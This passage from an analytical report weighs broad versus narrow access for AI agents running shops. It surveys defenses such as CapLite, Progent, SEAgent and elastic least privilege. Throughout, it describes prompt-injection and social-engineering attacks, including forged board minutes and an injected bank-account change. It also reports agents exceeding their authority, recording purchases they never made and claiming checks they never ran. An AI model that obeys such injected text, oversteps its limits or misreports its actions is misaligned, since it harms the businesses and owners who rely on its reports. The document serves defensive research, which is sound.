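Some of the new records plausibly helped. An agent that can see what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss by accident, which is why Anthropic added that information. But Anthropic counts a new procedure among the most important changes. Claudius now had to research a product's price and delivery time before answering a request, and it began quoting higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. The procedure depended on the research tools, but Claudius could already search the web in the first phase and had still hastily quoted low prices.

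It was less clear that the new CEO agent helped. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, and the number of free items halved. But it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects the shop may have made money despite the CEO agent. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

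Project Vend therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from broader access. The models, instructions, tools and set of agents all changed, and Anthropic acknowledges that it kept adjusting the setup without a clear division between phases. The employees who were its customers also began to tire of pushing for discounts. To isolate the effect of access, Anthropic would have needed to run two shops with the same model, instructions and kind of customer, and give only one of them the additional records.

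Claudius was also still easy to persuade. An engineer proposed locking in a price for onions to be delivered in January, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security job, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed "Big Dawg", then proposed changing that name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir, a human colleague, was now the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to step in.

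More information would have helped agents detect some of these tricks. At one of the vending machines in Andon Labs' report, people copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' names, so it had almost no way to tell the impostor from the employee. A unique account ID would have given it a way to do so. Nobody bought the laptops, because a person still had to complete each purchase.

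In other cases, the agent already had the information it needed and still made a bad decision. Another of Andon Labs' agents agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, even though the customer had spelled out the arithmetic. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the strongest example. Reporters tried both versions of Claudius, the second of which could place orders of up to $80 without approval. One reporter posted forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of Seymour Cash, the agent acting as Claudius's CEO. Claudius warned Seymour Cash that this looked like fraud, and Seymour Cash demanded confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour Cash accepted the minutes, and everything in the machine became free.

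Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window might have filled up, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to the public. Whatever the cause, the shop gave away its stock even though the agents had noticed the deception and knew how to check it. Anthropic suspects many of the project's problems came from training models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Access to more records wouldn't remove that tendency.

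Later agents have resisted at least some pressure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which Fortune journalists tried to trick Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that told it to treat a request as official. But it had also refused to buy firearms and marijuana, so it may have objected to the goods rather than detected the forgery. When dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo recorded purchases it hadn't made and then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

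### Andon Market

Andon Labs gave an agent much broader powers at Andon Market, a gift shop it opened in San Francisco in 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote 13 days after the shop opened, says the agent had access to the bank account, purchasing, stock and sales data, email, Slack, the phone system, the website, social media, hiring and staff schedules. This is more than the kitchenware shop's agent would have even with every scope the owner might grant.

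Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. In one week, it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged to sell local art and changed employees' schedules. If that work had been split among narrow agents, they would have had to pass information to each other constantly, since a delivery date can affect both stock and the staff rota.

An agent's description of its own work needs corroboration. Andon Labs had already reported that a vending agent made up a tool for filling Amazon carts and, when questioned, gave the tool's name and settings. Stan independently confirms that Luna used the card, email, a phone line and security cameras. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot disputes how independent Luna was, writing that people still had to "rubber stamp" its decisions.

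By September, the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Luna also struggled to use information it already had. It wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it and let one worker arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Seeing more could also lead to new errors. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the shop floor for a loose coaster, and asked an employee to remove it.

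These results show that an agent can have nearly every permission available at a shop and still manage it badly. They don't show that narrower access would have worked better, because Andon Labs ran no comparison shop with a restricted agent. Rent, a poor choice of stock and the cost of the model could all make a shop fail even if its agent had perfect information. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune he doubted people could run a vending machine much better than agents, but said agents perform less well as a business becomes more complicated.

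### Need or convenience

Critics reply that people often grant broad access because it is convenient, and only afterwards call it necessary. An owner setting up an agent late at night will probably approve whatever the connection screen requests. A developer may request every permission a future feature could use, to avoid asking again. Meta's list of seven permissions, for example, includes far more than a weekly report needs.

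Supporters of broad access can fairly answer that convenience has value. If the shop's agent handled 40 messages a day and had to request extra access for a quarter of them, the owner would receive ten requests a day, some at night, and might find it easier to answer the customers personally.

That answer justifies permissions the agent uses often. Withholding a permission the agent needs once a year causes one interruption, while granting it permanently leaves the business exposed every day. The shop's agent would read orders for almost every complaint, but it might never need to manage the business's assets at Meta. For each permission, an owner could therefore ask which ordinary task would fail without it and how often that task comes up. It would take usage records to find out how many existing permissions would pass this test.

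The builders of these agents have also withheld some powers. Anthropic gave Claudius a browser but no way to pay, and Andon Labs said in 2025 that it would keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it trusted its models and controls. Even Luna, which had a bank account and a corporate card, had to ask people at Andon Labs for new capabilities.

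## The case for wide reading, narrow acting and access that changes with the task

Several designs generalize the restriction on Claudius, which could browse but not pay. They let an agent read widely but change very little, or make changes only while a task requires them. Supporters hope to keep most of the benefit of context while limiting what a hijacked agent can do.

### Reading widely and acting narrowly

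The simplest version gives an agent standing permission to read and treats changes separately. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) proposes assistants that can operate the chat software around them, with separate permissions for reading details about messages, reading the messages themselves and changing anything. The assistant would preview each change, users could undo it, and bulk changes would need stronger confirmation than single ones.

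The kitchenware shop's agent could read the whole inbox, the orders, the product listings and the advertising reports. The owner could then limit its actions as follows:

- It may refund up to $50 on an order and $200 in a day.
- It may email customers only at the address on their order, and pay suppliers only into accounts that the owner has entered.
- It may draft social media posts and unusual replies, but the owner sends them.
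- It must ask the owner before doing anything hard to undo, such as sending out customer records or starting an advertising campaign.

The platforms' scopes can't express most of these limits, so the owner would need a gateway, a program that holds the access tokens and checks each request before passing it on. If the agent held the tokens itself, it could bypass the gateway.

Limits on amounts and recipients matter because an agent can still be tricked into misusing the tools its task needs. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks such as paying a bill and hides an attacker's instructions in the data their tools return. When the agent could use every tool, 48% of attacks succeeded. When seL4, a small operating-system kernel, blocked every tool the task didn't need, 7% succeeded. All the attacks that still succeeded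 used tools the task needed, and about half of them used the payment tool to send money to the attacker. A list of approved recipients would limit who the agent could pay.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested a stricter form of wide reading and narrow acting. Suppose the owner asks the agent to refund $18 on order 1047 and to confirm this to the customer at a particular address. Their system would work like this:

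1. A model that sees only the owner's request and the list of tools plans the changes, in this case one refund and one email. Nothing can add to the plan afterwards.
2. The model then searches the accounts, following up whatever it finds, but it can't change anything.
3. The system uses the results to fill in missing details and write the email.
4. Ordinary code checks each change before it happens. The order, amount and recipient must all appear in the owner's request, or the owner must confirm them.

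A malicious email could still affect what the agent reads and how it words its message, but it couldn't add a second refund or redirect the message. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. However, the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without the defense. A stronger model would probably do better, because most of the 15 models were small and in 43% of the failures the plan left out a change the task needed.

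A stronger model wouldn't help with an open-ended request such as "deal with the weekend's complaints", because the request contains no order numbers or amounts, so CapLite would have to ask the owner about every refund.

### Why reading is not harmless

This case assumes that reading is fairly safe, which critics can dispute. Any message the agent opens may contain hostile instructions, and the agent could later reveal any private record it reads.

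An agent can reveal private information without any hidden instruction. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers placed sensitive details in the mailbox of an agent's owner. When a tester asked for the text and a summary of each email, the agent returned confidential messages without removing the sensitive details. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reports attacks that misdescribed the task to get agents to disclose private information. Some of these attacks targeted live agents on Gmail and Notion test accounts. One defense, which tracked where data could go, blocked each attack the researchers demonstrated.

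Tools that seem read-only can also leak data through the web addresses they open. Xu and colleagues planted instructions to fetch an attacker's address, and undefended agents followed them in 85 of 168 attempts. CapLite, which only allows reads from destinations the owner has specified, stopped all 168. The shop's gateway would need a similar rule to keep an agent with "read-only" access from leaking the customer list.

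Hostile text can also mislead the owner through an agent that can't act. CapLite doesn't protect the agent's final answer, so a false supplier email could still lead the agent to report that an invoice was overdue, and the owner might then pay it.

These objections are much weaker for an agent that reports only to the owner than for one that also answers strangers. The case for wide reading therefore depends on what else the agent reads and does in the same session, which is a reason to divide the work.

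### Splitting the work between agents

Willison proposed one such division, the Dual LLM pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a privileged model that decides which actions to take and a quarantined model that processes untrusted text and can't influence that decision. The quarantined model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it issue a refund.

The models still have to pass information to each other, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains how they can do so safely. The quarantined model might find an email address in a message and store it under a label. The privileged model can then put the label in a tool call, and ordinary software substitutes the address when the call runs, so the privileged model never reads anything the stranger wrote.

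However, the stored value may be false. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL, a system based on this pattern, in a simulated smart home. The homeowner asked it to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but an attacker had added text to the message that made the quarantined model return the attacker's ID. The system then gave the attacker access. Similarly, if the shop's owner asked an agent to pay a supplier using the bank details in the latest invoice, a forged invoice could send the money to an attacker. Paying only into accounts already on file would prevent this.

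A business can also divide the work among several agents with different tools, but the team may be less safe than any of its members. Alhindi built five agents to handle a small firm's payments to suppliers. One read the suppliers' email, and the others checked invoices, approved payments, made payments and coordinated the work. Each agent followed Meta's Rule of Two, but text from the email could pass between agents and reach ones that could both see private records and make changes.

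Alhindi tested the team with an email from a supplier's usual address. The email contained a genuine invoice and an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the instruction reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and that agent changed the account 7 times. The attacker received no money, because the team had already approved the invoices with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

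Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a parser, a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The parser worked because an invoice has a few predictable fields, but a complaint about a broken mug doesn't, and the shop can't answer it properly from an order number alone.

#### When a warning gets lost

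When agents pass each other ordinary prose, they can lose track of whether anyone has checked a claim. Suppose the shop's reading agent writes, "The customer says the owner approved a refund, but this is unverified." A second agent shortens this to "The owner approved a refund." The agent that issues refunds then has no reason to check the claim before paying.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured the effect of losing that warning. Models had to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, including a $480 refund to a customer described in a support ticket. One version of the accompanying note marked the claim of authorization as unverified, and another stated that the action was authorized. Without the warning, approvals rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B.

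The warning could be lost without anyone deliberately removing it. Hu ran the notes through one model that summarized them and another that shortened them for storage, and three decision-making models then approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions. A better summarizer kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, but the two models tested with it still approved 43% and 48%. The summarizer often moved the warning to the end of the note, where it was no longer clear that the warning was about the authorization.

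Instructing the models to reject unverified claims helped some of them and made another refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends attaching a claim's status to it as structured data that the deciding model reads directly. At the shop, the gateway could keep a field called "approved by owner" that only the owner's login could set. It would refuse any refund above the cap when the field was empty, however confidently an agent described the approval. Most of the models Hu tested were small, and stronger ones may notice a missing approval more often, but this check doesn't depend on the model noticing.

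### Rules that change with each task

Other designs keep a single agent and change what it may do as the task proceeds. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest writing permissions in a language that software can analyze formally to work out how each new rule changes an agent's overall power. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this.

A Progent policy lists the tools an agent may call and the inputs it may give them, so it can allow a refund on order 1047 only. A model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it reads anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, an SMT solver, compares each proposal with the current policy. A change takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool call that the current policy forbids. Any other change needs approval.

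In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The agent needs more tools for this, so the change requires approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows automatically to allow messages to that name alone.
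4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Sending email would widen the policy, so the agent can't do it unless someone approves.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, the system automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the requests, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes needed approval, so a careful owner wouldn't have to review many requests.

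Progent did less well in a later test by Xu and colleagues, who had each of their 15 mostly small models write its own policies. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 16.7% to 4.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 59.4% to 43.8%. The policies allowed some harmful actions and blocked some necessary ones. The solver can prove that a new policy is no wider than the last, but it can't check whether the first one suited the task. Progent also always allowed certain tools for reading, and 21 of 168 attempts to leak data by fetching a web address succeeded.

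SEAgent, a system from Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, meaning that it enforces fixed rules the agent can't change. It doesn't rely on a model to write those rules. The people who set it up label each tool by what it affects, how sensitive its actions are, and whether the information it returns is private or comes from an unreliable source. SEAgent then records how information moves during a task and, before each tool call, checks whether the path that led there matches a forbidden pattern. One default rule blocks sensitive changes after the agent has read unfiltered outside information, and another blocks sending email after it has read sensitive personal data.

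SEAgent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test. On API-Bank, a different benchmark used to measure its effect on ordinary work, correct tool use fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. The loss was concentrated in tasks that needed two tools, where correct use fell from 74% to 50%. In a modified version of the API-Bank test, with SEAgent's memory component switched off, correct use on two-tool tasks fell only from 79% to 71%, and the rules didn't wrongly block any of those tasks.

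The table compares the main results. The attack figures all come from AgentDojo, but the researchers used different models and task sets, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than those between rows.

| Design | Tested by | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Ordinary tasks completed without it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task's tools, enforced by seL4 | Alhindi | 48% | 7% | 68% | 58% |
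| CapLite | Xu and colleagues | 16.7% | 0% | 59.4% | 28.1% |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same in both cases | About the same in both cases |
| Progent, with mostly small models | Xu and colleagues | 16.7% | 4.9% | 59.4% | 43.8% |
| SEAgent | Ji and colleagues | 39.1% | 0% | 73.0% (API-Bank) | 68.3% (API-Bank) |

All of these designs greatly reduced successful attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks lost ranged from almost none to more than half. Alhindi's 10-point loss was too small to distinguish from chance. The setup was also favorable, because the agent received exactly the tools used in the benchmark's model solution, and a shop owner wouldn't have such a solution.

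SEAgent's low rate of false alarms may not carry over to a shop. In the modified API-Bank test, its rules wrongly blocked two tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labeled as unfiltered, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues point out that labeling Wikipedia as trusted would solve the problem. But the shop's agent would trigger the same rule whenever it read a complaint and then tried to issue a refund, and the owner couldn't reasonably label every customer's email as trusted.

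### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose making extra permissions temporary and increasingly expensive. Their scheme has five parts:

- The baseline is what the agent always holds. For the shop, this might be permission to read new messages from customers.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain unless the owner changes the policy. It might include reading orders, editing listings and issuing refunds.
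- The ceiling is a set of combinations that the agent may never hold, even if each permission is within the envelope.
- A lease is the period for which the agent holds an extra permission. In the paper's example it lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- The budget pays for extra permissions by the minute and refills over time. If it runs out, the agent loses all of them and returns to its baseline.

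A program outside the model issues the permissions and enforces the limits. At time t, it charges the agent at this rate:

ρ<sub>t</sub> = s(Π<sub>t</sub>) × Σ<sub>g</sub> h<sub>g</sub> w(x<sub>g</sub>)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ρ<sub>t</sub> is the cost in budget units per minute.
- g is an extra permission that the agent currently holds, and Σ<sub>g</sub> adds up the costs of all of them.
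- x<sub>g</sub> is what that permission covers, such as reading order records.
- w(x<sub>g</sub>) is its power. The suggested values are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which includes changing other people's access.
- h<sub>g</sub> is a factor that makes repeated requests more expensive. It starts at 1. In the paper's example, each earlier request adds 0.25, and that addition halves every 30 minutes.
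- Π<sub>t</sub> is the set of risky properties that the session has acquired.
- s(Π<sub>t</sub>) is a multiplier that rises as those properties approach a forbidden combination.

The multiplier is s = 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present. Parkinson and colleagues use the Rule of Two as a ceiling, so the forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. With one of these three properties, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. A third would make the multiplier infinite, so the program refuses the request however much of the budget remains.

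Suppose the shop's agent starts with its baseline permission to read customers' messages. This gives the session one risky property but uses no units. If the agent then requests access to the product listings, which are public, it uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. If it also requests access to order records, the session gains sensitive data, which doubles the multiplier to 3. The two added permissions now use 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 units a minute, ignoring the small amount a repeated request adds. The agent can reduce this to 3 by giving up access to the listings. If it asks to issue a refund or send a reply, the program refuses.

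Giving up access to the order records wouldn't help, because the agent may still remember what it read. Properties therefore stay with a session until the system discards its memory. A separate agent that never read customers' messages could read orders and create discount codes for a sale. With one permission to read and one to write, it would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 over 20 minutes, out of a full budget of 600 in the paper's example.

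Elastic least privilege is an untested proposal. The paper illustrates it with a short simulation of a coding assistant, using settings chosen to make its behavior visible. A hidden instruction leads the assistant to collect private code and try to publish it. The assistant obtains eight private repositories before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and it loses access to all eight when the budget runs out. The ceiling, not the budget, stops it from publishing the code.

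The budget limits how much extra access an agent can hold and for how long, but an agent can leak data in seconds. The researchers therefore recommend applying the ceiling to irreversible actions or requiring approval each time. They also warn that a hijacked agent could deliberately use up the budget and stop legitimate work, and that the scheme fails if the agent has another route to the accounts, such as a long-lived Shopify token saved on the assistant's laptop. The agent would see in advance how much of the budget each permission would use, but nobody yet knows whether this would lead it to choose less powerful tools.

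### Answering a customer

Suppose a customer asks a shop where her order is. To answer, the shop's agent has to read a stranger's text, look up private data and send a message. The ceiling in elastic least privilege would block the agent from sending the message. SEAgent's rule about email would also block it if the owner had labeled customer records as sensitive personal data. A strict rule therefore prevents the agent from doing its main job, and the owner has to find a safe exception.

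The owner could approve each reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a light burden for someone at a desktop computer, since someone who asks for an email expects to check it. But they warn that even a careful reader can miss private data encoded in invisible characters. Customers would also get no answers overnight, and an owner who sees 40 drafts a day may stop reading them closely.

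Starting a new session doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the new session would need the customer's question and the order record before it could reply, and would then have the same properties. Parkinson and colleagues say that a trusted step must first turn the question into something safe to pass on. Each of the remaining remedies weakens one of the three properties.

*Limiting the private data.* Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture retailer whose chatbot handles returns and cancellations. Once a customer logs in, the chatbot can see only that customer's records for the rest of the session, so a customer who hijacks it gains little. An outsider could still trick a customer into pasting in a malicious message that leaks the customer's data through a link. The retailer would also have to move some of its customer service from email to a page that requires a login, because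 a sender's address is weak evidence of who wrote a message.

*Limiting the recipient.* The gateway could send each reply only to the address on the order. If a stranger asked about somebody else's casserole dish, the reply would go to the buyer. Ji and colleagues suggest a looser check, that the recipient's address belongs to a trusted domain, but this would do little for a shop whose customers mostly use public email services. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which each permission to release private data covers one message to one destination and works only once. Limiting the recipient doesn't help if a genuine customer persuades the agent to include other people's details, so the agent should also be unable to see other customers' orders.

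Some designs limit how a stranger's text can influence an agent. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a quarantined model reads an incoming email and assigns it to one of a few fixed categories. The rest of the system can then treat the category as trusted, because a hostile email can only cause a wrong choice from the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a related method, in which the system turns a customer's message into a database query and removes the message before a model writes the answer.

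The shop could combine these remedies for routine questions:

1. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an order number and a category, such as "late delivery", "damaged item" or "other".
2. The gateway checks that the order exists and that the category is on the list. It sends everything in "other" to the owner.
3. A second model receives the category and that one order, but none of the customer's words, and writes a reply.
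4. The gateway sends the reply to the address on the order.

An instruction hidden in the email could make the first model choose the wrong order or category. A customer would then receive a confusing message about their own purchase, which is a much smaller harm than a leaked customer list.

This arrangement wouldn't detect a lie. If a customer with a genuine order sent a photo of someone else's broken mug, the first model would correctly report a damaged item. Shi and colleagues similarly say that Progent can't prevent attacks that need only the permissions required for the user's own task. The $50 cap would limit the loss from each false claim, but the agent would need some other way to judge whether the claim was true.

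The arrangement also gives up much of the context that makes an agent useful. With the late casserole dish, the second model would never see the courier's message about the missing apartment number. An agent would have to search the inbox to find it, which would again expose the agent to text from strangers. The shop could let a read-only agent investigate such cases and draft a reply for the owner to approve, but the owner would have to see the draft before the depot returned the parcel on Thursday. The shop can therefore keep more of its automation if more of its customers' questions are routine.

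## Whether seeing more helps an agent notice deception

A cap on refunds limits how much money a lie can cost, but it doesn't help an agent recognize the lie. Supporters of broad access think being able to read more records does help, because the agent can cross-check a claim or request against them before acting on it.

### What a comparison can reveal

In the earlier example, an email asks the kitchenware shop to pay a supplier's invoice into a new bank account. The agent can notice the change only if it can compare the account number with the one on the supplier's earlier invoices.

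Some kinds of fraud are visible only in an account's history. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that spend money, covers 20 kinds of fraud, and in six of them identity checks find nothing because the identity is genuine. For example, a genuine supplier might add a few dollars to each invoice. The agent can notice this only if it knows what the shop used to pay.

An agent that can read the old invoices still has to interpret the difference correctly. Suppliers do change banks, so the agent can tell from the invoices that the account is different, but not whether the notice is genuine. To find that out, someone has to contact the supplier by a route the sender doesn't control, such as the phone number already on file.

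### An agent that compared its records

Some of the most direct evidence that agents cross-check comes from *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection. The researchers built simulated workplaces for five professions, each with 50 to 60 files. The agent could read and change the files, handle email and open web pages. In each of 120 cases, the researchers put hostile content in one of three places the agent would come across during its work: a file of instructions for a task, an email that seemed to come from a colleague, or a web page.

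They tested five models in a main agent program and one of those models in two others. They ran every case three times, for a total of 2,520 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. The table shows the attack success rates in the main program.

| Model | All attacks | Web pages | Email | Instruction files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
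| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Across all combinations of model and program, attacks through instruction files succeeded 69.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% for email and 38.4% for web pages. These rates don't predict how often a shop's agent would be fooled, because the researchers refined their attacks against leading models.

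The failed attacks are more informative about cross-checking. In one, an email from a trusted colleague asked the agent to change a value in its records. The agent compared the new value with five other sources, found that they agreed with each other and contradicted the email, and treated the request as likely fraud. When the researchers then placed the false value in one of the workspace's own files, the agent noticed that the file disagreed with the rest and rejected the value again. It accepted a false bank routing number only after the researchers had falsified several records, so that every source it consulted agreed.

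Web pages with altered figures failed for a similar reason. The researchers tried 12 versions, and none worked on any leading model, because the agents found different figures in their local files and used those instead.

An agent that could see only the email or the web page couldn't have made these comparisons, so the results support the case for broad read access. But the results come from the researchers' account of how they designed the attacks. Nobody ran the same attacks on an agent without the files, so we don't know how much the files helped.

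To help an agent notice deception, the records most worth giving it seem to be those that outsiders can't change. Anyone can send a message to a shop's inbox, and customers can write order notes. But if only the owner can edit the list of suppliers' bank accounts, a stranger can't make that list agree with a false invoice. That protection disappears if the agent can edit the list. In Alhindi's test of a payments team, an injected instruction led an agent to change a supplier's account on file. Any agent that later checked the attacker's invoice against that file would have found a match. Cross-checking is therefore a reason to give the agent read-only access to the list.

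Comparing the recipient's address with the workspace's contact list was the simplest check and one of the most reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never sent data to an address missing from the list, whatever the researchers tried. The shop's gateway could make the same comparison in ordinary code, without a model.

### When more context made agents easier to fool

Two smaller experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest the opposite. In the first, they ran eight financial cases in conversations of different lengths. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.0% of the time in conversations of 10 turns, 75.0% at 40 turns and 77.5% at 64. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 75.0% at 10 turns to 95.0% at 64. The researchers think that the agent learns more about who its colleagues are and how the team works in a longer conversation, which makes it more willing to follow instructions from sources it trusts.

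Another possible explanation is that a shorter conversation produced fewer leaks because it contained fewer writing requests. The last 16 turns of the full-length conversation were requests for reports, emails and checklists, and each gave the agent another chance to include something it shouldn't. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that extra context is harmless, but it doesn't show that reading more records caused the failures.

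In the second experiment, the researchers hid five secret values in each of eight cases and counted how many appeared in what the agent wrote. When the files and emails identified colleagues by name, the agent leaked all 40. When job titles replaced the names, it leaked 19. The researchers explain that the agent trusted the message because it matched the sender's name to a colleague it already had information about.

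That is also a form of cross-checking, but the agent compared names, which an impostor can copy, so a match is weak evidence of who sent a message. Andon Labs' vending agent had the same problem when it could see people's Slack names but not their account IDs. Hiding names would be impractical for a shop that has to write to its customers. Giving the agent something an impostor can't copy, such as an account ID or the result of an email authentication check, would be more useful.

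Agents also checked some claims much more carefully than others. Wei and colleagues compared three attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that used similar web pages and sought the same data. When a page told the agent to update a record, the agent consulted several sources and refused, although in one case it repeated the false value in its warning. When a page only reported that two records didn't match, the agent checked nothing and included the false claim in a report to a senior manager. It had access to the workplace's records each time, so the difference was whether it consulted them. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

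### Records that agents didn't use

Agents carrying out tasks seem to skip most of the checks available to them. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 30 apps for payments, shopping, messages, travel and other parts of daily life. Another model impersonated someone the user might trust and tried to talk the agent into sending money or revealing private information. The agent could compare the impostor's claims with the user's contacts, files and account records. Every model checked fewer than 32% of the points it could have checked.

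Agents that checked more did not reliably suffer fewer losses. On the Chinese-language tasks, DeepSeek-v4 checked 31.6% of the points and the attacker succeeded in 75.0% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 checked only 9.5% and the attacker succeeded in 18.1%. When the researchers added safety instructions, the attacker's success against GPT-5.4 fell to 0.6%, although the model still checked only 15.8% of the points. An agent can avoid being fooled by refusing suspicious requests without investigating them. But the study's five measures don't include how often an agent refuses honest requests, and a shop would lose business if its agent refused every unusual one.

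Some agents also reported checks or actions that never happened. One said it had already called the police when it hadn't used any tool. Safety instructions made another model, GLM-5, check about twice as many points, but its unsupported claims also rose from 187 to 221. The shop owner should therefore use the log of tool calls, not the agent's word, to confirm that a check happened.

An agent can open the right record and still miss important information in it. *TRACE* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which an agent processing a $45,000 invoice retrieves a supplier record marked as requiring a review by the purchasing department. The agent's written procedure doesn't mention that field, so it notes that the supplier is approved and low-risk, and continues processing the invoice. In a worse failure, the agents in Project Vend recognized a forged document as probable fraud but later accepted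 it.

An agent that runs a business well may still be bad at spotting fraud. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online stores for a simulated year in which about a quarter of the suppliers turned fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at avoiding fraud and made middling profits. All the models had the same tools, so differences in access can't explain the ranking.

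The models in that test also couldn't remember the whole year. When an agent's working memory filled up, the software deleted the oldest part, and the agent kept only what it had saved in up to 20 notes. An agent that had dealt with a dishonest supplier in March might know nothing about the supplier in September unless it had written a note or looked up the old messages.

### Judging each email alone

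Agents that see one message at a time vary greatly in how well they notice deception, which suggests that wide reading isn't essential. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) showed agents the sender, subject, text and links of a single email. The agents could take actions such as reporting the email, archiving it, replying, clicking a link or providing information, but they had no mailbox to search.

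All six agents in the first experiment caught every phishing email from older public collections. The researchers then had one model write new phishing emails while another repeatedly revised the writer's instructions, using each agent's responses as feedback. These emails fooled four of the agents much more easily. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly resisted them, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email written with instructions tuned against any of the six. In a further test on nine other agents, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the requests.

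Some models can therefore recognize this kind of deception without any history, at least in small batches of synthetic emails. Others might benefit from more records, particularly because agents missed more of the emails that presented a request as part of work already under way. When the researchers removed that framing, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 58%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 67% to 92%. When they replaced it with appeals to authority and urgency, both agents caught all the emails.

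An agent with access to the mailbox could check a claim about work already under way. If an email refers to something the shop agreed last Thursday, the agent can look for that conversation. None of the agents in *AgentPhishing* could do this. The agents in *ClawSafety* could search their workplaces, but requests that fitted their current work fooled them too, so being able to check doesn't guarantee that an agent will.

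It is tempting to compare the two studies' success rates and attribute the difference to what the agents could read. That would be a mistake, because the studies differ in several other ways:

- Wei and colleagues used injected instructions and falsified records, while Tan and colleagues allowed only persuasion and excluded explicit attempts to override the agent's instructions.
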